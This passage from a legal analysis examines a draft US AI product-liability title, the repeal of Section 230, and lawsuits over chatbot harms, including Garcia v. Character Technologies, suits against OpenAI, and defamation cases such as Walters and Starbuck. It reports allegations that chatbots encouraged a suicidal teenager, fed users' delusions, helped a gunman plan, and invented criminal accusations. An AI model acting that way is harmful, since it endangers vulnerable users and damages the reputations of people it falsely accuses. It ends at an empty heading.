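Because the clause is not limited to FTC rules or to federal law, a claimant could cite a breach of the GUARD Act's age-check requirements or, perhaps, of a state law on chatbot safety.

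### When a business that uses AI is liable

Title VII puts most of the liability on developers. A deployer, such as a review site that licenses another company's model to summarise reviews, would not be liable just for using the model as intended. Section 712 would treat the site as a developer in two situations:

- **Substantial modification.** The site deliberately changes the model in a way that its maker neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and this alters its purpose, function, design or intended use. Ordinary customisation under the licence would not count, nor would a change that only reduces risk.
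- **Intentional misuse.** The site deliberately uses the model contrary to its intended use, and this causes the harm.

Under Section 732, a deployer may also be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but it is unlikely to recover much from a bankrupt company. This matters most to businesses that use models from small start-ups or foreign developers. A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making its system available there, but that does not guarantee that the developer can pay.

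If the developer is in the case and can pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that did nothing wrong. If both contributed to the harm, each "may be held jointly and severally liable for the portion" it caused. Joint and several liability normally lets a claimant collect the full amount from either defendant, so limiting it to each one's portion makes little sense. Barnes & Thornburg reads the draft as imposing joint and several liability, but a defendant with a small share of the blame would surely rely on the word "portion."

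### Who could sue, and for how long

Section 731 would let the U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue in federal court. They could seek damages, court orders and reasonable legal fees. The U.S. Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, but the draft doesn't set an amount.

That list does not include companies, although the heading of section 711 refers to "harm to business or consumer" and the draft defines "person" to include corporations. A business that lost money because of a faulty AI system might have to rely on state law or ask an attorney general to sue.

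An individual claimant does not have to be the product's user. If the product's cleaning advice led to harmful fumes, a neighbour who breathed them could sue, as could the person who asked for the advice. Other members of Congress have since made proposals for such third parties. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would lower the barriers to third-party suits against AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Another bill, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

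Claimants would have four years to sue from the date they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The period would not run while a claimant was under 18, so someone injured at 13 could generally sue until they turned 22.

Section 721 would stop companies from using their terms and conditions to avoid these claims. It would void any term that waives a right, rules out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability for harm under the title. A clause limiting damages to the price of a month's subscription would probably fail. The effect on clauses that send disputes to private arbitration is less certain. They keep claimants out of court, but a separate federal law protects them, and section 721 does not mention that law.

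### How Title VII differs from the original AI LEAD Act

Title VII closely follows the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Richard Durbin and Hawley introduced as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025. Both have the same four grounds, definitions of design and harm, and rules for deployers. Blackburn became a cosponsor of that bill on 19 March 2026, the day after she released her draft, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk.

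The biggest difference is that the draft drops S. 2937's provision applying the law to any suit filed after enactment, even if the injury came first. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warned that this provision raised due process and fairness problems. Under the presumption against retroactivity in *Landgraf*, a family whose child was injured before Title VII took effect would probably have to rely on state law.

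The draft also replaces the bill's definition of AI, which covered almost any software that makes or assists decisions, with one from a 2020 federal law. The new definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. It is narrower but still includes medical software and the systems that choose posts for a social media feed.

The draft leaves out the bill's findings, including one in which Congress would have declared that the Act set liability rules "without implicating expressive speech". A court would not have had to accept that statement, but without it claimants lose a small argument against free-speech defences. The draft also omits a clause that expressly let states adopt stronger protections.

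### Most state law would survive

Losing that clause would make little practical difference, because section 734 displaces only conflicting state law, and a stricter state rule does not necessarily conflict with a federal one if a company can obey both. Section 1701 preserves generally applicable law "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, so it would appear to protect a state's ordinary product liability rules from section 734 even if they conflicted with Title VII.

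If the person injured by the cleaning fumes lived in a state that did not require proof of an alternative design, they could bring a state claim under that easier rule alongside the Title VII claim. A state could also pass a law protecting developers that followed an approved safety standard. Such a law might defeat claims under the state's own law, but it could not block a federal claim, because Title VII does not treat compliance as a complete defence.

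It is harder to say whether a state law written only for AI is "generally applicable". Even if it is not, section 734 would displace it only to the extent that it conflicts with Title VII. The question matters because 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

The White House wanted a much stronger federal override of state AI laws than Blackburn's draft provides. Two days after she released it, the White House asked Congress to displace state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) calls the draft's approach more limited.

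### Eighteen months with both sets of rules

Under section 1703, the liability titles would take effect about eighteen months before the repeal. If the draft became law on 1 March 2027, the main dates would be:

- **28 August 2027.** Titles I, V and VII take effect. The FTC can begin enforcing the duty of care, and individuals can sue under the AI LEAD Act.
- **1 March 2029.** Section 230 ends.

Nothing in Title VII prevents a defendant from raising Section 230 between those dates.

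Claimants might argue that Title VII overrides Section 230 because it is newer, more specific and provides that a developer "shall be liable" if the claimant proves a ground. But courts are reluctant to find that Congress implicitly repealed one law by passing another when both can operate. Section 230's list of exceptions does not include federal civil claims in general. In *Roommates.com*, the court protected the site's open text box even though some of the housing claims were federal. The draft's timetable also helps defendants, because keeping Section 230 for two years would suggest that Congress expected it to keep working until then.

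A developer could therefore probably raise the defence, but it would still have to meet Section 230's conditions, one of which is that the claim treats it as a publisher. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains that plaintiffs describe chatbots as defective products partly so that their claims do not meet this condition. This does not always work, because some courts have extended the immunity to product design, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Learning from Section 230*. The developer must also show that someone else provided the harmful information, which would be very difficult in the bleach case if its own model had composed the advice.

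The overlap would matter more to companies whose AI selects or repeats other people's material. A social network's recommendation system appears to fit Title VII's definition of AI. If the system kept showing a teenager videos about extreme dieting, the family could claim under Title VII that its design was defective. Until March 2029, the network could answer that other users had made the videos, and in many courts it would have a serious Section 230 defence. After that date, the repeal of Section 230 would remove that defence, and the network would have to defend the design itself.

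Some claimants could wait until Section 230 is repealed before suing. A person who discovered an injury and its cause in September 2027 could sue until September 2031, more than two years after repeal. Waiting might not help, because the company could argue that Section 230 still protects what it did before repeal. Congress could avoid both disputes by stating whether Section 230 applies to Title VII claims during the overlap.

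### Is an AI system a product?

Critics argue that product liability is suited to products whose behavior their makers can predict. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that AI models are "nondeterministic" (the same input can produce different outputs), so training one is unlike designing a car. RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), which attacks the GUARD Act, calls this unpredictability "not a defect" but a core feature of how models generate answers.

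This objection is much stronger against strict liability than against the claim for careless design. A developer can know that some users will receive a dangerous answer, even though it may not know which users. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper about invented legal citations, goes further and argues that fabrication can be a calculable result of a model's structure and input and is therefore "a foreseeable engineering risk". A design claim asks whether the developer took reasonable precautions against that kind of risk. Under strict liability, a developer might have to pay even after taking every available precaution. Supporters could defend that result by arguing that the company can spread the cost among its customers, but this argument supports compensation without showing that the product was badly designed.

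Cato also worries that companies might hold back useful improvements if releasing a model with unknown flaws could bring a lawsuit. Developers find some problems only after release, as OpenAI did when users noticed that one of its models flattered them excessively. Title VII partly addresses this concern by limiting design and warning claims to foreseeable risks. It would give less protection to a company that keeps offering a model with a fault it knows about, and Cato itself thinks developers should be held responsible for knowingly releasing flawed tools.

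Proving that a defect caused the harm is also difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that injuries can be hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risks. Responsibility may also be divided among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the deployer and the user. To make a defect easier to prove, Title VII allows a court to infer one if the incident is of a kind that "ordinarily" results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes.

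Lanphear replies that nobody yet knows what ordinarily happens with a large model, since its behaviour depends on its training, safeguards, setting and prompt. She adds that state law usually requires claimants to rule out other reasonable explanations, whereas Title VII requires them to show only that other causes were not the *sole* reason for the harm. The inference is easy to defend when a medical device suddenly delivers ten times the right dose, but it would be much harder to apply to a model's long conversation with a distressed user.

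Others object that the person who misuses a tool should be responsible for the misuse. An article in Reason applies this principle to AI as it would to firearms. But product liability law has long required manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, and Title VII does the same. If a user worked hard to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, the developer could argue that the misuse was unforeseeable or that the user, not the design, caused the harm. Those arguments would be weaker if a child could get past the safeguards by repeating a request.

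A developer might also argue that holding it liable for a chatbot's answer punishes speech protected by the First Amendment, since a chatbot mostly produces words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge observed that the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM are speech", according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute suggests that if AI output is not speech, the company would have no basis for Section 230 immunity either, but Section 230 protects services that carry "information" from others, whether or not the First Amendment covers that information. Calling a chatbot a product in a statute would not settle the constitutional question, though a claim about a missing age check would be easier to defend than one about the ideas in an answer.

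Cato thinks existing consumer protection law is probably enough and fears that defending private suits would drain money from small developers even when they win. Title VII has no exemption for small companies, and the prospect of recovering legal fees would encourage some suits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, stresses that the AI LEAD Act prescribes no particular development steps. That leaves a small company free to choose cheap precautions but unsure whether a jury will consider them adequate.

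*Law Proofing the Future* favours private insurance as a more efficient way to cover unexpected losses from AI, just as insurance already covers car accidents and medical bills. Insurance could pay an injured person without years of argument over what counts as a defect. On its own, though, it would give developers less reason to make their systems safer, unless insurers charged careless companies more. Limiting private suits to careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises would address much of the concern about unpredictable systems while still giving developers a reason to make them safer.

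## Suits over harm to chatbot users and their victims

Families can already sue chatbot makers under state law, without the AI LEAD Act. Since 2024 they have sued over suicides, delusions and killings that they blame on chatbots. The companies usually argue that they did not cause the harm, that they had no duty to prevent it, or that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots produce. Section 230 has played little part in the best-known cases.

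### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, including celebrities, teachers and fictional figures. Users can also create their own characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded its developer, Character Technologies, after leaving Google. Google had refused to release a chatbot model they had worked on there, citing its safety and fairness policies.

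Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts her allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to assume were true.

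Sewell was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and many of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Another character presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He withdrew to his bedroom, quit the school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

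In February 2024 Sewell's parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen what she would say if he could come home right now. The chatbot replied, "Please do my sweet king." Sewell died by suicide soon afterwards.

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. In May 2025 she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go ahead, including product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

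Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway noted that courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products, so she barred product claims over "ideas or expressions within the app" but allowed Garcia's claims over its design. Those claims covered the lack of age checks, reporting tools and a way to exclude indecent content, as well as the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and appearing to type.

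The company also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. In her view, the company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why the similarities mattered. She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about hateful posts to a language model.

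Conway left open whether Character AI's outputs are protected speech, and the company could have raised the question again with more evidence. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law overstated the ruling when they told supporters in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the outputs "are not protected speech".

Florida negligence law does not usually require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person. Conway instead relied on the rule that someone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, which allegedly contributed technology to the chatbot and knew of its dangers.

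#### Did anyone raise Section 230?

*Garcia* is not a precedent on Section 230 in either direction. Judge Conway's 49-page order does not mention the law, which she would have had to discuss to reject a claim of immunity under it. Five months after the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported that nobody had yet invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) mistakenly reports that the judge rejected the companies' claims of immunity under the law.

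The First Amendment defence may help explain the omission. If a company calls a chatbot's replies its own speech, it is harder for the company to argue that someone else provided them. The law professor Goldman noted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the defendants relied on listeners' rights, which let them avoid saying who had published the words.

Users write many of Character.AI's characters, but Garcia alleged that even these depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data. If so, the company was at least partly responsible for their replies, which would also have weakened a Section 230 defence that relied on users having written the characters.

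#### The settlement

The First Amendment scholar Calvert (2026) reports in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that news of a likely settlement broke in January 2026. Brown reports that by May, Character.AI and Google had settled with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and Conway never revisited the question of speech.

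### *Raine* and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "closest confidant", validated his most destructive thoughts and drawn him away from his family. Their claims include strict product liability.

OpenAI disputes what caused Adam's death and points to problems he already had. As Calvert describes its answer, the company says that ChatGPT repeatedly refused his questions about self-harm and directed him to crisis lines or trusted people more than 100 times. These referrals are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but the Raines could ask why a system that had detected the danger so often kept the conversation going.

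Seven more suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, followed in California in November 2025. In one, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blames his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases coordinated in San Francisco. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers *Shamblin* and other suits first filed in Los Angeles. Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions before trial, such as what OpenAI must disclose about GPT-4o, while each family keeps its own claim.

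In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another suit, over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His lawyers say that ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). The family says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the family can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame earlier problems for the death, as it does in *Raine*.

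Some of the suits concern harms other than suicide. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued at the same time, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

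On 1 December 2026 KQED described the San Francisco families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

#### Suits by the states

State attorneys general have taken a different approach. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their evidence includes the age rating OpenAI claimed for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have each sued Character.AI.

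State suits over deception avoid several of the problems that families face in their own suits. Section 230 offers little defence against claims about OpenAI's own statements about its products, because no one else supplied them. The First Amendment protects misleading advertising much less than other speech. A state can also usually prove deception without showing that a chatbot caused a particular death. But the main remedies are penalties and court orders, which may do little for an injured family.

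### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. One was Tiru Chabba, a manager at a food service company who was visiting the campus on business. In May 2026 his family filed a federal lawsuit against OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the shootings.

The family alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about his state of mind, his politics and his obsession with mass shootings. They say ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and gave him information he used to plan the attack, including which weapons to use and when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" based on information widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal.

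The family expected OpenAI to invoke Section 230, so their lawyers answered the defence in the complaint. According to Brown, they argue that ChatGPT reasons and communicates directly with its users, unlike a "passive repository" for what other people post. They also argue that OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating and developing the information in ChatGPT's answers, which would make the company an information content provider.

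The second argument is stronger because it uses the statute's own test. OpenAI's public statement suggests it might reply that the facts came from other people's websites. But the family objects to how ChatGPT selected those facts for a man who had described his obsession, and to encouragement that did not come from any website. If a court accepted that account, Section 230 would probably not protect OpenAI.

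In September 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. Neither argument depends on Section 230, so repealing it would not affect either.

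Victims of an attack by a chatbot user have a harder case than the user's own family, because another person chose to commit the crime. The estate of a Connecticut woman faces this difficulty. It alleges that ChatGPT fed her son's paranoia, telling him that her blinking printer was a surveillance device, before he killed her and himself. A company can more easily deny foreseeing an attack if the user asked a few neutral questions than if he spent months describing violent plans.

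### Why families plead defective design

Lawyers developed this strategy in suits against social media companies, where Section 230 is a much greater obstacle. An important early success was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Parents alleged that a Snapchat filter showing how fast a user was moving had encouraged their sons to drive at the speed that killed them. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted.

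The same court now asks what a company would have to do to meet the duty the plaintiff proposes. If the company would have to monitor other people's posts, Section 230 bars the claim. A claim that the company should check ages or limit late-night notifications is more likely to survive, because those steps concern its own product.

Two juries have since found against social media companies. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had not kept children safe from predators online. Days later, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media and the harm that followed. Brown explains that the woman's lawyers argued that the case was about addictive features, not other users' posts.

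The verdicts show that jurors sometimes blame a product's design for psychological harm, but each jury heard different evidence. Lawyers in the California state litigation were preparing for another round of test trials in the autumn. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. The companies could offer that violence as another explanation for the teenagers' distress.

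Chatbot plaintiffs have less need to avoid Section 230, since the company's own model writes the replies. A design claim still helps them because it gives them an answer if the company invokes Section 230, lets them seek strict liability, and, as Conway's ruling shows, can keep the case from depending on the content of the conversation.

#### What the Ninth Circuit decided in *California v. Meta*

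One trial judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, is handling thousands of federal suits against social media companies. She ruled that Section 230 barred claims over some of Meta's features but not others, and Meta appealed before trial. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), issued on 10 August, three Ninth Circuit judges dismissed the appeal because they had no power to hear it yet.

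Federal courts normally allow one appeal, at the end of a case. Meta relied on an exception for rulings that meet three conditions:

1. The ruling settles the disputed question for good.
2. The question is important and completely separate from the merits of the case.
3. An appeal after the final judgment would come too late to protect the right at stake.

The judges concentrated on the third condition. An immunity from suit is a right not to face trial, so a defendant loses it once the trial takes place. A defence to liability is a reason the defendant should win, and an appeals court can still apply it after the trial. The court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, as the Tenth Circuit had held in 2016. Meta did not meet the other conditions either, because Gonzalez Rogers had said she might reconsider and because applying Section 230 requires a close look at what the plaintiffs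 allege.

The Ninth Circuit left Gonzalez Rogers's rulings in place without deciding whether Section 230 covers addictive design. Judges can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start. But in federal courts in the western states, where many technology companies are based, a company that asks for dismissal and loses must now usually hand over documents and go through a trial before it can appeal. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal sooner, but Gonzalez Rogers had already refused such a request from Meta over an earlier ruling. Section 230 is therefore already somewhat less useful to defendants than it was before August, without any action by Congress.

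The judges wrote in the opinion that subsection (c)(1) "merely renders certain conduct lawful". If Congress repeals Section 230, a company sued afterward over something it did before the repeal could quote that sentence to argue that its conduct was lawful at the time and that courts should not apply the repeal to it. The judges were not considering repeal, so the remark would not bind a later court.

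### Garcia's allegations under Title VII

Title VII of Blackburn's draft would probably not apply to a death in 2024. But suppose the same events happened after it took effect, and Garcia sued under section 711 for careless design, inadequate warning, a broken promise and a dangerous defect.

Garcia would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An age check alone might not have been enough. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024, so enforcing the company's own rating would have let a 14-year-old in. She would have a better argument for a separate version for minors that excluded sexual role-play and did not let characters insist they were human.

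She could also propose a crisis protocol. Garcia testified that when Sewell mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. In *Raine*, OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to outside help many times, which is evidence that such a feature is practical. It also shows that referrals may not be enough, so Garcia might have to argue for ending the conversation or contacting a parent.

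The draft's GUARD Act could make this part of the case easier to prove. If a court treated the Act's age-check rules as product safety rules, a company that let Sewell use its chatbot without a proper age check would be offering a defective product.

**Warning to a minor.** Garcia would have to prove that the company knew or should have known of the danger. She alleged that Google employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words, and the founders had worked on that technology at Google. Because Sewell was under 18, the court would have to presume that the danger was not obvious to him.

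Sewell's mother would still need to show that a warning would have made a difference. She says she would have kept him off the app had she known the risks. Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app. A notice inside the app might not have reached her, so her lawyers would do better to argue that the company should have warned parents directly, for example in the app store.

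The age rating could support a claim that the company broke a promise that its product was suitable for 12-year-olds. The company would reply that a rating is a general guide, not a guarantee. It would probably answer the strict liability claim, which alleges a dangerous defect, by arguing that Garcia still had to propose an alternative design.

Causation would be the hardest part of the case. The company could point to Sewell's diagnosis, his trouble at school and the loss of his phone. It could also argue that "come home" was part of a fictional romance and that the chatbot had no basis for interpreting the phrase as a reference to suicide. Garcia could answer that the diagnosis came months after he started using the app, and that he had already told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. The company's records of the conversations would be crucial. Garcia told the Senate that the company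 had refused to let her see her son's last messages, claiming they were trade secrets.

**Psychological harm.** Sewell's death plainly counts as harm under Title VII. The draft's wider definition of harm would matter more to survivors like Hill and Works, because it covers emotional distress and some distortions of behaviour. It might also help Garcia sue over her own emotional distress. Conway dismissed that claim partly because the chatbot's conduct was not directed at Garcia and she was not present. Title VII has no such requirements, although a court could limit distress claims to "highly offensive" conduct.

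Garcia might also find it easier to keep Google in the case. Title VII defines a developer to include anyone who designs or codes an AI system, and she alleged that Google had built the original version of the model.

The families of the Florida State victims could also sue under Title VII, and OpenAI could not win just by showing that Ikner had broken its rules. The families would still have to prove that the chatbot's design was a proximate cause of the deaths, even though the gunman chose to kill.

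### What repeal and Title VII would each add

| The company's defence | Effect of repealing Section 230 | Effect of Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else provided the content | Removes the defence | None; the defence remains until repeal |
| A chatbot is a service, not a product | None | Removes the defence, because every AI system is a product |
| The company had no duty to the victim | None | Weakens the defence by creating federal duties on design and warnings |
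| Something else caused the harm | None | Little; the claimant must still prove causation |
| The First Amendment protects the output | None | None; Congress cannot override the Constitution |

Repeal would have changed almost nothing in *Garcia*, where the company did not use Section 230 as a defense. It would matter far more in the social media cases. Gonzalez Rogers called the law "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims against Meta, and repeal would let plaintiffs challenge the features she excluded.

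Title VII would help chatbot plaintiffs more, because they would no longer have to persuade each state's courts that software is a product. They could also challenge how the company trained the model as well as the app's features. Challenges to training are difficult under Conway's distinction between design and expression. Juries would still have to decide why a particular person died, often when that person had several serious problems.

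### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, most injury claims over them would probably fail. Calvert thinks a plaintiff would then have to meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement, which few conversations about despair would satisfy.

Goldman considers it obvious that words are speech, whatever produced them. He says a court can ask who the speaker is, but not whether there is any speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised Conway's ruling, and the free-speech group FIRE argued that it broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) supported an immediate appeal.

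Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that if chatbot output had no protection, governments could, for example, forbid chatbots to say anything that recognised more than two genders. She also stresses that users have their own right to receive information, and she compares chatbots to violent video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011.

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who opposed immunity for libellous AI output, is wary of liability in these suits. He told Bloomberg Government that great literature is often emotionally manipulative and that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide. He does not think a jury should decide whether that was reasonable, especially when only a tiny fraction of the audience comes to harm.

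Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, replies that a chatbot does not communicate anyone's thoughts. He calls it "purely a process of statistical correlation" that runs on its own once its makers set rough limits. Conway's use of Barrett's opinion follows similar reasoning, that there may be no expression for the Constitution to protect if no person chose the message.

Bergman's argument could hurt his own clients, who say that Character.AI deliberately gave its chatbots human mannerisms and built them to keep children talking. The more control the company had over what the characters said, the more easily it can call the result its own expression. He also gives too little weight to readers, who can learn from a chatbot's answer even if nobody intended it.

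Still, treating the output as speech would not settle every case. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, points out that incitement, threats and sexual exploitation are not protected just because they use words, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves. Volokh's comparison with literature also has limits, because Sewell's chatbot, unlike a Shakespeare play, was answering a particular child who had told it he was suicidal. Garcia told the Senate that a human adult who sent Sewell the same sexual messages would be in prison.

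Conway tried to avoid the problem by separating the app's design from its ideas. Goldman calls that line illusory because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He also regards design choices as expression. He added that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, since the First Amendment did not let governments require them online. The Supreme Court has since undermined that argument by upholding, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their users' ages.

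Some design claims should therefore survive even if courts decide that chatbots produce speech. A rule that keeps 14-year-olds out of sexual role-play, or alerts a parent when a child talks about suicide, does not punish a company for expressing an idea to adults. Companies would have the strongest First Amendment defence against claims that a model's training made its replies too sympathetic to despair, or led it to discuss death as freedom too readily. Title VII would allow such claims under federal law for the first time.

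## Suits by people whom AI output defames or depicts

A chatbot can harm people who have never used it by generating false accusations against them or sexual images with their faces. People who are falsely accused usually sue for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In three of the best-known American cases against AI companies, courts have so far not based a ruling on Section 230.

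### *Walters v. OpenAI*

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. In a second conversation he pasted only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet, but then produced a false summary in which the foundation was suing the radio host Mark Walters for fraud and embezzlement.

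Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost on summary judgment in May 2025. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reasons, any one of which would have been enough for OpenAI to win. The court held that ChatGPT's summary was not defamatory because a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, had received "flat-out fictional" answers before, and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

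The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would sometimes invent things. The court answered that this rule would amount to strict liability, because anyone who ran a language model would be liable for every mistake it made. Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its precautions industry-leading. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

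OpenAI did not rely on Section 230, which is missing from the list of authorities in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). OpenAI argued there that the outcome would be the same for "a newspaper, book, or blog", a revealing comparison because Section 230 does not protect a newspaper's own articles.

*Walters* is a trial court's decision about an unusually well-informed reader. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* points out that the decision leaves open what happens when users do not know that an answer is false.

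### *Starbuck v. Google*

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck complained to Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained again in February 2024 and wrote to the company twice in the summer of 2025. He is now suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI products generated after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a conviction for assault and involvement in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

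Claims Journal said the suit was about Bard, but Google had retired that name in early 2024. Bard's answers matter mainly as evidence that Google knew of the problem.

On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, that anyone at Google was sufficiently at fault, or that he had suffered damage. Google did not raise Section 230, and the opinion does not mention it.

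Delaware's lenient pleading standard decided the motion. Starbuck only had to describe facts that could possibly support his claim, whereas federal courts require the claim to be plausible. He alleged that Google's AI had produced output stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered" bias against people like him. Google replied that he could not accuse the system of constantly making things up and then rely on its output. Adams declined to reject either allegation before the parties had exchanged evidence.

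Google's objection is sound. Those admissions may be worth very little at trial, because a model can generate a precise figure or a confession without access to usage records or design documents. Starbuck's letters are much better evidence, because they could show that people at Google knew about the false accusations and did nothing. Nobody had shown the judge the letters, and their value depends on which statements they identified.

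Google also pointed to its warnings that AI answers may be wrong. The judge would not consider them yet, because the complaint did not mention them and she could not tell which users had seen which warning. She distinguished *Walters* because that case ended only after the parties had gathered evidence. Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

Google could still raise Section 230 later, but it would need to identify someone else who supplied the accusations. Starbuck alleges that the system invented even its sources. Volokh and Bambauer, two law professors who discussed the case for the Hoover Institution, think Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

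### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*

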